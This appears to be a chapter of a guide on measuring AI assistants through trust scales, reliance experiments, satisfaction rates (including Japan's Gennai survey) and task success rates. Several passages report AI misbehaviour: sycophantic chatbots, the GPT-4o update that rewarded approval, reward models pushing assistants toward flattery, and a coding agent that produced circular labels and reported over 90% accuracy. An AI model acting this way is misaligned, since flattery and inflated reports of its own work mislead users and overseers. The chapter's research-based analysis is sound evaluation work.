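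There is a good practical case for scoring trust and distrust separately. A newcomer with no grounds for either might answer 1 to every item, which gives an overall score of 3.5 after the unfavourable items are reversed. A regular user who completely trusts the assistant with poems and completely distrusts it with references might answer 7 to every item, which gives an overall score of 4.5. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, so a tester who saw only the overall scores would think the two users were similar.

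The statistical case is weaker. Even the two-factor model missed one of the researchers' three standards of fit (0.103 on a measure of error that should be below 0.06). All the trust items are favourable and all the distrust items unfavourable, so wording alone could produce two factors, as it seems to have done with the System Usability Scale. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that theory supports the distinction. They also point out that positive emotions correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (-0.17), while negative emotions correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (-0.32). One would expect this pattern from two attitudes, but also if some people choose high numbers on every questionnaire, since that habit pushes all four correlations upwards.

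### Intended and observed reliance

Scharowski's participants watched somebody else's car and chatbot, so they had no chance to rely on either. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) came closer to behaviour by giving people short written scenarios. In one, an AI assistant had previously helped the reader choose a phone plan, which had turned out either well or badly. Participants filled in the twelve-item scale and rated statements about what they intended to do, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." In two studies of 270 people each, trust scores predicted these intentions better than age, education, gender or a general tendency to trust machines did. Statistical models that included the trust score accounted for at least 70% of the variation in intention.

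McGrath's team also made a short form for tracking trust over time, since stopping people every few minutes to answer twelve questions is impractical. Its three items are being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further studies, with about 180 people each, the short form separated good assistants from bad ones at least as sharply as the full scale and predicted intentions about as well.

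All three items in the short form come from the favourable half of the scale, so it can't measure distrust as a separate attitude, and none of them concerns the assistant's honesty or motives. McGrath's team chose the items partly because they correlated with intention, so it isn't surprising that they predict intention.

More generally, a strong correlation between trust and intention supports the wording of the items, but it is weak evidence of what people do when they see a real answer. Each participant rated both in the same sitting, about a hypothetical system, and "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" mean nearly the same thing.

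At first sight, Srinivasan and Thomason's single trust question predicted observed reliance well. They grouped all disagreements by the trust rating the person had given after the previous problem. The switch rate rose with trust, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

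Those correlations compare levels of trust rather than individual people. Each point is an average over everyone who gave a certain rating, so there are at most eleven points, and averaging removes most of the scatter between individuals. The points can therefore lie close to a straight line even if one person's rating is a poor guide to what that person will do next. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) found notably low correlations between trust and dependence on an AI among 149 people who judged patterns in abstract figures with its help. What the researchers had told participants about the system's reliability predicted their behaviour better than trust did.

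### Four experiments with right and wrong assistants

To find out whether people calibrate their reliance, researchers need to control how often the assistant is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) does this in four experiments that share a basic procedure.

Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in short text chats and answered those questions again. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. The instructions warned participants that the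 advisor might not always be correct.

The first four chats gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth chat it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of people who then adopted the adviser's answer:

| Experiment and adviser | Told the correct answer after each chat? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
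|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, chat | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, chat | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, chat | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, chat | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: AI, one-line hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: AI, one-line hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI, chat | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human, chat | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, the last question for each of the 123 students was one they had been very unsure about. Their average confidence was 21%. Jones and colleagues estimated the share who would have changed their answer by chance as (1 - c)/2, where c is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives about 40%. Far fewer students followed the adviser that had always been wrong, so they had learned something from the track record. But 61% still followed it after being told four times in a row that it had argued for a wrong answer.

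The exit survey shows how much an attitude can differ from behaviour. Students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser's advice in a real situation. The adviser that had always been wrong scored 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the one that had always been right. So the students said they were unlikely to follow the wrong adviser, a few minutes after most of them had done so. They may have meant it. They had almost no view of their own on the last question, and a confident argument is hard to resist without one.

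Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students but never told them the correct answers, and the effect of the track record disappeared. The adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 89%, compared with 90% for the one that had been right four times. The students' ratings reflected the track records slightly better than their behaviour did. They estimated that the always-right adviser had said false things less often than the other two, but they couldn't tell the half-right adviser from the always-wrong one.

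These experiments used different students, so in Experiment 3 Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 people to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion much harder. The last question was now the one on which the student had been most confidently correct, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who followed it was overrelying on it. Again, the adviser's track record mattered only with feedback. Without feedback, 48% of students gave up their correct answer when the adviser had always been wrong before, compared with 38% when it had always been right, a difference small enough to be chance.

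Some students in Experiment 3 saw only one line stating the supposedly correct answer, with no conversation. Far fewer followed it (17% overall, compared with 42% for conversations), so much of the conversations' influence came from their arguments. With feedback, the track record affected whether students followed the advice for these hints too. Students may therefore have learned how reliable the adviser's answers were without forming anything like a relationship with it.

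In Experiment 4, adults recruited online took advice from either an AI or another participant, and everyone got feedback. In the first chat where adviser and advisee disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed, but a perfect record made almost no difference for human advisers. One reason may be that human advisers explained themselves badly even when they were defending a true answer. They made false statements in 35% of those chats, compared with about 5% for the AI.

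Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost through evidence of mistakes more than it is earned through evidence of success. The high starting point is clear in all their data, but it is less clear whether success adds any trust. In one exploratory comparison, a perfect record raised the AI's persuasiveness from 74% to 90%.

In the pooled experiments, an AI arguing for the truth was more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood only when people were already confident. The difference was about 17 percentage points at 90% confidence and about one point at 50%. A persuasive advantage for true answers could help people sort good advice from bad without feedback, but people mostly consult assistants about things they are unsure of, when that advantage is small.

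Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they gave nearly equal ratings to the explanations that the always-wrong adviser had made honest mistakes (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). In Mayer's terms, they could tell that the adviser lacked something, but not whether it lacked ability or benevolence.

These experiments are a severe test, and probably an unrepresentative one. Real assistants don't usually defend an answer assigned to them, and the participants weren't paid for being right. Five short chats in one session are also very different from months of use. But the condition without feedback is the more realistic one, because people who ask an assistant about a rash, a contract or a quarrel rarely learn the correct answer right away.

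### Attitudes that change while behaviour does not

Of the AI's persuasion tactics that Jones and colleagues coded, flattery had the most robust association with success. Chats in which the AI's first message flattered the participant had about two and a half times the odds of ending in agreement, but the researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so they can't say that it was the cause. Legislators in California and New York have been considering warning labels, on the theory that people who know about this sort of influence will resist it.

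*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that theory on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's banner also said that this harms relationships.

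The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Neither warning reliably changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The fullest warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as it reduced trust in performance, but only the reduction in trust was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the 0.09 estimate runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so it includes reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance was worth caring about. The result for making amends is firmer, at least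 for the fullest warning, because its interval excludes a useful improvement. The safest conclusion is that the labels had little effect on trust and at most a small effect on influence. Both measures of influence were also self-reported, and the study didn't check whether participants apologised.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured a decision with consequences. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and had them decide in advance how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The decision was binding on anyone who won. Some people first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody, and the researchers told them truthfully which of these they would do.

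People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.64 against 4.35 out of 7, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations). The trust questions covered competence, honesty and loyalty, which correspond closely to Mayer's ability, integrity and benevolence. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance.

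The design can't quite show that a large difference in trust came with no difference in reliance. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people who followed either kind of adviser would give similar amounts. The AI also endorsed what people already wanted to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who plans to give £30, hears that £30 is generous and then gives £30 may have relied on the advice heavily or not at all. Srinivasan and Thomason avoid this problem by leaving out the cases in which the person and the AI agree. Since there is no correct amount to give to charity, nobody can calculate overreliance or underreliance here.

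This probably also explains why Maier and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between AI and human advice while Jones and colleagues found a large one. Jones's advisers were told to disagree on the last question, which had a right answer that participants might not know. Maier's advisers mostly agreed with participants about a personal choice. Advice can change behaviour more when it differs from what the person already thinks, and a trust questionnaire doesn't measure whether it differs.

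### Whether asking about trust changes reliance

Psychologists have found that asking people about something can change what they do about it afterwards, which they call the question-behaviour effect. When a tester measures both attitude and behaviour, a person who has just rated an assistant as "deceptive" or "reliable" might treat its next answer differently because of the questionnaire.

Schrills and colleagues designed their experiment to detect this. They varied the length of the trust questionnaire and whether people answered it before the first or second block of tasks. Neither affected how much people depended on the AI.

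Srinivasan and Thomason ran a simpler check, which matters for their own method because they asked about trust after every one of thirty problems. They compared people who gave these ratings with people who didn't:

| | Rated trust after each problem | Did not rate trust |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Overreliance | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Underreliance | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.9% | 60.2% |

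People who rated their trust did slightly better on all three measures of error, but these differences are reported without a statistical test. Schrills's experiment split 149 people into four groups, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. Still, two null results with different tasks and questions are encouraging. Testers can reasonably ask about trust during a session, and cautious testers can leave the questions out for a random part of the sample and compare the results.

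### Why more trust is not a better result

Companies like to report that users trust a new version of an assistant more than the old one. Suppose the invented table of 100 disagreements describes the old version, and the new one is exactly as accurate but sounds more confident. Users now switch to its answer in 51 of the 60 cases where it is right, up from 42, and in 24 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, up from 14. Underreliance falls from 30% to 15%, and overreliance rises from 35% to 60%. With two options per problem, the number of correct final answers falls from 68 to 67, even though users trust the assistant more and use its answers more often.

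Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors cause. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about those who accept a wrong diagnosis than about those who ignore a right one. Either error does little harm when an assistant suggests films.

Trust that an assistant has earned can also do harm. In Jones's third experiment, students whose feedback showed that their adviser had been right four times out of four had good reason to trust it. When it then argued for a false answer, 67% of them gave up a correct answer to follow it, compared with 21% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. The first group had no way to notice that this case was different.

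Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that adjusted its explanations to the user's trust, using Llama 3.1, a small language model from 2024, on the science questions. When a user's trust rating was above 8 out of 10, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and when the rating was below 5, it gave reasons in favour. People with very high trust did better when they were given reasons to doubt the answer. Across both extremes of trust, overreliance fell from 56% to 42% and underreliance from 65% to 44%, while correct decisions rose from 58% to 68%.

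## Satisfaction rates and what they count

Companies and governments that introduce an AI assistant often announce what share of its users are satisfied. A satisfaction rate is easier to understand than a trust score and takes one question instead of twelve. But two people can honestly compute very different rates from the same answers, and the rate covers only the people surveyed.

### From five answers to one percentage

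The usual question offers five answers, from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied". To get a rate, the tester cuts this row of answers in two and counts the people on the favourable side. Most testers count the top two answers. Suppose 100 people rate an assistant like this:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Very satisfied | 15 |
| Somewhat satisfied | 40 |
| Neutral | 25 |
| Somewhat dissatisfied | 12 |
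| Very dissatisfied | 8 |

The headline depends on where the tester cuts and what happens to the 25 neutral people:

| Rule | Calculation | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only "very satisfied" | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Count the top two answers | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Count the top two and leave out neutral people | 55 / 75 | 73% |
| Count everyone who is not dissatisfied | 80 / 100 | 80% |

Of the thirteen scientists from the climate assessment, 54% were satisfied by the usual count. The rate is 70% if we leave out the three neutral answers and 77% if we count them as satisfied. All three calculations are correct. Neutral answers are the main difficulty in calculating a satisfaction rate because people choose "neutral" for different reasons. One person had good and bad experiences that cancelled out, another has barely used the assistant, and a third wants to finish the questionnaire.

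A satisfaction rate also discards most of the detail in people's answers. A second assistant could have the same 55% rate with 50 of 100 users very satisfied, 5 somewhat satisfied, 5 neutral, 5 somewhat dissatisfied and 35 very dissatisfied. Its rate would be higher than the first assistant's (50% to 15%) if only "very satisfied" counted, but lower (60% to 80%) if everyone who wasn't dissatisfied counted.

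A satisfaction rate can miss changes over time in the same way. If all 40 "somewhat satisfied" users of the first assistant became very satisfied, its rate would stay at 55%, but if ten neutral users became somewhat satisfied, it would rise to 65%.

A satisfaction rate is safer than an average in one respect, because it uses only the order of the answers. Testers keep this advantage and lose very little if they decide which answers count as satisfied before seeing the results, and then report the count for each of the five answers.

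### Ratings of a task, a session or a single answer

Satisfaction rates collected at different moments are not interchangeable. Suppose someone does five tasks with an assistant. She is satisfied after each of the first four, but during the fifth the assistant deletes her notes. If the tester asks after each task, four of her five ratings are favourable, or 80%. If the tester asks once at the end of the session, her only rating will probably be unfavourable.

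A rating after each task helps the tester find the task that went wrong, while a rating of the whole session is closer to the opinion the user leaves with. Frequent questions interrupt the work, and people tire of them.

Companies with a live product often rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. These cost almost nothing and collect reactions to real requests, which no laboratory can fully imitate. But rating is voluntary, and most people don't do it. If an assistant gives 10,000 answers and users rate 200 of them, 150 with a thumbs-up, the approval rate is 75% but covers only 2% of the answers. Users may have liked the other 9,800, disliked them or not read them.

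A satisfaction rate calculated from clicks also gives more weight to users who click more often. If one enthusiast gives 40 thumbs-up and twenty other users give one thumbs-down each, 67% of the clicks are favourable, although only one of the 21 users approves. A company can avoid this by counting each user once, but to find out what users who didn't click thought, it would have to ask a random sample of them.

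A thumbs-up also doesn't show what the user liked. Someone may press it because the answer was correct, because it was quick, or because it agreed with them.

### The Japanese government survey

Denominators are a problem in ordinary surveys too. Gennai (源内) is a generative AI service that Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁) built for government employees. According to the agency's outline of the roll-out, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a large trial for about 180,000 employees was to start in May 2026. From 21 August to 18 September, 6,439 people from ministries and other state bodies answered the agency's 22-question web questionnaire. On 30 October the agency announced that 71.7% were satisfied and that 31.2% used Gennai rarely or never.

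It is tempting to read those two figures as shares of the same group. They aren't, as the breakdown in 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026), a Japanese news report, makes clear:

| How often the respondent used Gennai | People | Asked about satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost daily | 669 | yes |
| 3–4 times a week | 711 | yes |
| 1–2 times a week | 1,698 | yes |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 | no |
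| Registered but never used it | 325 | no |
| Not registered | 1,349 | no |

The agency asked only the 3,078 people who used Gennai at least once a week how satisfied they were. Of these, 16.0% were very satisfied, 55.7% somewhat satisfied, 19.4% neutral, 7.2% somewhat dissatisfied and 1.7% very dissatisfied. The 71.7% is the sum of the top two answers, or about 2,207 people, who make up 34% of everyone who responded.

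The 31.2% is the 1,687 people who hardly ever used Gennai plus the 325 who had registered but never used it, divided by all 6,439 respondents. The numerator leaves out the 1,349 people who had not registered, although they weren't using it either. If we include them, 3,361 of 6,439 respondents, or 52%, used Gennai rarely or never. If we instead leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator, the figure is 40%.

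It would be wrong to replace "71.7% satisfied" with "34% satisfied". An employee who has never opened Gennai is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it, so it makes sense not to ask. The 1,687 occasional users are a harder case, since they had some experience and might have had an opinion. The satisfaction rate among everyone who had used Gennai at all would be 46% if no occasional users were satisfied and 82% if all of them were. The agency could have narrowed that range by asking them.

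日本時事新聞 warns its readers about the denominator, but such warnings get lost when others repeat a figure. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), an English summary of the survey, describes the 71.7% as the share of all survey respondents who said they were satisfied. That would be about 4,617 people, more than twice the actual number.

A similar filter appears in an older survey by Chiba Prefecture, next to Tokyo, which invited its staff in August 2023 to answer a questionnaire about generative AI on the internal website. 千葉県's *生成AIの利用状況に関する全庁アンケート結果* reports that about 70% of users felt their work had become more efficient. The exact figure was 67.1%, or 106 of the 158 people who had used AI at work. Another 266 respondents had not used it, so the 106 were a quarter of all 424 respondents. Seventeen users answered "don't know", and leaving them out would have raised the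 rate to 75%.

### People who don't answer and people who leave

All these calculations cover only people who responded. The 6,439 respondents in the Gennai survey equal about 3.6% of the 180,000 employees in the trial. With 3,078 answers, the 95% confidence interval around 71.7% runs from about 70% to 73%, but this range is valid only if the respondents are a random sample of weekly users, which they are not. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, or people with complaints may have been, and collecting more answers in the same way would not show which.

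People also differ in how they came to be users. 中野区's *Microsoft 365 利用者アンケート及び Microsoft 365 Copilot 効果再検証の結果について* (2025) describes surveys by the local government of Nakano, a ward of Tokyo, of two groups with licences for Microsoft's assistant Copilot. One group of 103 had been assigned licences, and the other group of 108 had volunteered. Keeping the groups separate was sensible because volunteers have already decided that they want the tool. But the ward surveyed the assigned users in January 2025 and the volunteers in July, so a difference between the groups could also come from six months of changes to Copilot.

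The word "user" can also mean different things. デジタル庁 (2025) counted any of its own employees who had used Gennai between May and July 2025 as a user, which gave about 950 users among roughly 1,200 employees, or about 80%. In the 2026 survey, 74% of respondents had used Gennai at least occasionally, but only 48% used it weekly. A satisfaction rate among "users" could refer to the occasional users or only the weekly ones.

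When dissatisfied people stop using a tool, they drop out of the denominator, so the satisfaction rate can rise without anyone becoming more satisfied. The Digital Agency plans a second Gennai survey for about January 2027. Suppose that by then half of the roughly 274 dissatisfied weekly users have stopped using Gennai, and nobody else's usage or opinion has changed. The satisfaction rate would rise from 71.7% to 75%.

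The satisfaction rate can fall even when more people are satisfied. The agency is also planning basic training for people who rarely use Gennai. If the training produced 1,000 new weekly users and 600 of them were satisfied, the rate would fall to 69%. To interpret a change in the rate, readers need to know how many people started using Gennai and how many stopped.

### Satisfied without much benefit

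Satisfaction is not the same as benefit, even when the denominator is clear. The agency asked the same 3,078 weekly users how Gennai had changed their working hours. Of these users, 54.4% felt that it saved them at least an hour a week, and 34.6% noticed a change of less than an hour either way. Since 71.7% were satisfied, at least 17% of weekly users were satisfied without reporting that they had saved an hour a week.

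They may well have had good reasons. When the agency asked what had improved, 1,498 people chose quicker first drafts, which spared them from starting with a blank page. Some commented that they used the saved time to work more thoroughly, so their hours stayed the same.

Users can be satisfied with a service they have seen fail. Among weekly users, 949 (31%) had run into answers of low accuracy or reliability, but only 9% were dissatisfied overall. This means at least 675 people had received poor answers and still called themselves satisfied or neutral. A tool that is sometimes wrong can be worth having, so we can't infer from a high satisfaction rate that the answers were good.

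The agency also estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week. It replaced each range of hours with a single value, such as 2 hours for "1–3 hours", and counted "don't know" as zero. This average covers the same respondents as the satisfaction rate. If the other 3,361 respondents saved nothing, the average over all respondents was about 53 minutes a week.

### The experiments with flattering assistants

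In those cases, people were satisfied with something that helped them less than one might assume. People can also prefer an assistant because of something that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much.

They first checked how common it was by giving 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had decided that the writer of every post was in the wrong. On average, the models decided that the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

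Two experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people each imagined having written one of four of these posts and read an AI's reply. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each person a reply that either took the writer's side or said the writer was in the wrong. They also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine.

In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards people rated the chatbot, how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how average ratings from the flattered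 group differed from those of the criticised group:

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

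People discussing their own conflicts rated a flattering chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than a non-flattering one's on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). Flattery also raised their belief that they had been right by 1.03 points (0.81 to 1.26) and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75). A company that compared the two chatbots by satisfaction would therefore choose the flattering one despite these effects.

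People did not seem to notice the flattery, and they described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about that person's point of view, which may partly explain why people felt less need to make amends. A friendly tone, by contrast, affected how people saw the AI but not whether they thought they had been right.

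The experiments don't show how flattery compares with a balanced answer. In the second experiment, the critical chatbot was told to find fault with everyone, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Some of the 800 people had presumably been in the right, and for them the critical chatbot was more misleading than the flattering one. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged the writer to be wrong, but participants had no stake in them. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

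The preference for flattery was fairly mild. If 0.46 points was a 9% difference, people rated the critical chatbot about 5 out of 7 for quality, even after it had told them for eight rounds that they had behaved badly. Many people evidently value an assistant that disagrees with them, though slightly less than one that doesn't.

### When approval becomes the training target

A mild preference can have large effects once developers train a model on it. In a common method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the assistant to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If flattering answers get slightly better ratings than frank ones on average, the adjustment pushes the assistant towards flattery over a huge number of answers, even if nobody wants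 a flattering assistant.

Cheng and colleagues think that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more likely to agree with users, and that developers have little commercial reason to prevent this because people come back to assistants that agree with them. Their experiments support the claim that people prefer such assistants, but they didn't train any models, so the claim about training is an inference.

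The best-known case is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised nearly everything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI publicly explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

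Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the other results were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision.

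OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, so the episode doesn't prove that they alone caused the flattery. It does show why the live comparison was a poor safeguard. If a company trains a model to win approval and then checks it by measuring approval, the check can't detect approval won in the wrong way, such as by flattery. The company needs a different kind of test, such as asking the model about plans known to be bad and counting how often it endorses them.

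Flattery began before that update. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and it also sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

### What satisfaction is good for

Satisfaction is worth measuring in its own right, not only as a substitute for results, because users are the authority on whether they liked something. If a user finds an assistant's answers long-winded and its tone condescending, an expert who thinks the answers are excellent can't correct her about that. Some answers, such as a bedtime story or a limerick, are mainly meant to be liked.

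Satisfaction can also reflect benefits that nobody thought to measure and that a count of correct answers would miss. In comments on Gennai, one respondent described finishing a set of guidelines in about three months, when the work would previously have gone to a contractor for six months to a year. Another said they could now work while raising children without sacrificing family life.

Dislike also matters because people who dislike a tool and have an alternative tend to leave, and even an assistant that completes every task correctly can't help people who no longer use it. In the flattery experiments, participants' quality ratings and their stated likelihood of returning rose together, though Cheng and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone came back. Of the 3,361 government employees who reported using Gennai rarely or never, 994 regularly used another AI service.

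Some of those 994 may have tried Gennai and found it worse, and others may never have tried it. The most common reason for not using it, given by 1,166 people, was that they didn't know how. The satisfaction rate among weekly users would not have revealed that problem. To find out whether people stop using Gennai because they dislike it, the agency would have to ask the same employees about their satisfaction more than once, and ask those who stop why they stopped.

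## Task success rates and who decides what counts as success

Almost a third of Gennai's weekly users had run into inaccurate answers, but most of those users still said they were satisfied or neutral. To find out how often an assistant's work is right, someone has to check it. A task success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but someone first has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as success and appoint a judge.

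### The choices inside the rate

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents that operate a web browser. The 74 tasks included finding information on live websites and taking actions on copies of real sites, such as ordering food or sending an email. Each agent received every task in its original wording and in four rewordings. A language model wrote the rewordings while playing a particular kind of person, such as a student or a retiree.

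The choice of tasks strongly affects the score. With the original wording, the agents completed 88% of the work on technology tasks on average, but only 48% on productivity tasks. A test with more technology tasks would have given all nine agents higher scores without any of them being better. Li and colleagues also dropped twelve tasks because the website blocked automated visitors or did not load. This makes the comparison between agents fairer, but the scores then exclude failures that users would face, such as an airline's website blocking the agent from buying a ticket.

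Tests also need a limit on time or effort, which was 100 turns for these agents. A task that an agent would have completed after the limit counts as a failure. That is reasonable if users would have given up by then, but misleading if they would have left the agent running overnight.

Evaluators also choose whether to give credit for partly finished work. On the information tasks, an agent's score was the share of requirements it met, so meeting three out of four earned 75%. On the action tasks, the agent either passed or failed. Across all the reworded tasks, average completion was 44%, but the agents fully completed the task in only 646 of 2,664 attempts (24%). The whole gap comes from the information tasks, where the published totals imply a score of about 50% with partial credit and about 11% without it.

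Partial credit makes sense when part of the result is useful, as with a list of eight hotels when the user wanted ten. It makes less sense for a flight to the right city on the wrong day, which meets most of the requirements but is worthless. Even when the task is to find information, a user may care about one requirement far more than the others. One simulated user asked for a simple dinner using a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and the agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it 2 out of 5.

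Testers must also decide whether to average over tasks or over people. Suppose Ana attempts 20 tasks with an assistant and succeeds at 18, while Ben attempts 4 and succeeds at 1. Together they succeeded at 19 of 24 tasks, or 79%. But Ana's success rate is 90% and Ben's is 25%, so the average of their rates is 57.5%. The 79% describes the tasks the assistant received, while the 57.5% describes what a typical user can expect. The two figures differ whenever more successful people also attempt more tasks, which is common outside the laboratory because people who keep failing tend to stop.

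### The data-science hiring task

Work can also meet a success criterion and still be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, published in October 2026, measures completion and correctness separately. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes to do the same task with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

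The task came from the company's hiring process for data scientists. Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a substitute, such as treating a sharp drop in meetings as a sign that someone was leaving.

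Predicting leavers can easily become circular. If the notebook defines leavers as people whose meetings dropped, and then predicts leavers from their meetings, the prediction will be almost perfect but meaningless. The researchers had already found that the agent made this mistake when someone simply pasted in the instructions, and that it reported an accuracy of 90% or more.

Two graders with data-science expertise scored completeness on four items: a recommended method with reasons, code that ran from start to finish, example outputs and a discussion of how to deploy the system. They scored validity on four others, including whether the notebook handled the missing data and avoided circularity. Each item earned 0, 1 or 2 points.

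The median notebook was 50% complete, and scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Eleven notebooks contained circular labels, and none of the eleven people who submitted them noticed. That is 55% of all 20 notebooks, but 73% of the 15 that had a trained model and could therefore contain the error. The 73% figure is a better guide to how often people make the error when they finish a model, because five of the nine notebooks without the error had no trained model.

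The researchers also coded how much of the decision-making each participant left to the agent. The more the participant stayed in charge, the less complete the notebook was (a correlation of −0.59) and the better the participant could explain it afterwards (0.73). One designer sent only two prompts, one with the instructions and one asking whether the result met the requirements. The notebook scored 100% for completeness, but the designer could not answer any of the researchers' questions about how it worked.

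The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants who handed the implementation to the agent averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered it themselves, but the paper reports no statistically significant link between delegation and validity.

The 30-minute limit probably affected who did well. Applicants for the real job had several days and no AI. Six of the twelve participants with less data-science expertise produced code that ran completely and gave example outputs, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts spent more of their time exploring the data and questioning the agent's choices, so ranking the notebooks by completeness would have tended to favor the less expert participants.

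Before the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with more trust were later more satisfied with using the AI (0.53), more confident in the output (0.68) and more likely to think they had succeeded (0.45), but graders did not find their notebooks significantly more complete or more valid. With only 20 notebooks, 17 of them scored for validity, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It did detect the links with satisfaction and confidence in the same small group, so people's good impressions did not come from the quality of their notebooks alone.

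### Choosing a judge

The hiring study needed experts because no program can decide whether a substitute for missing data is reasonable. When a result has a fixed form, an automatic check is cheaper and applies the same rule every time, though it can still make small errors in reading answers. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, a program compared the conditions that participants named with the doctors' list, allowing for misspellings. The researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found that the program had wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

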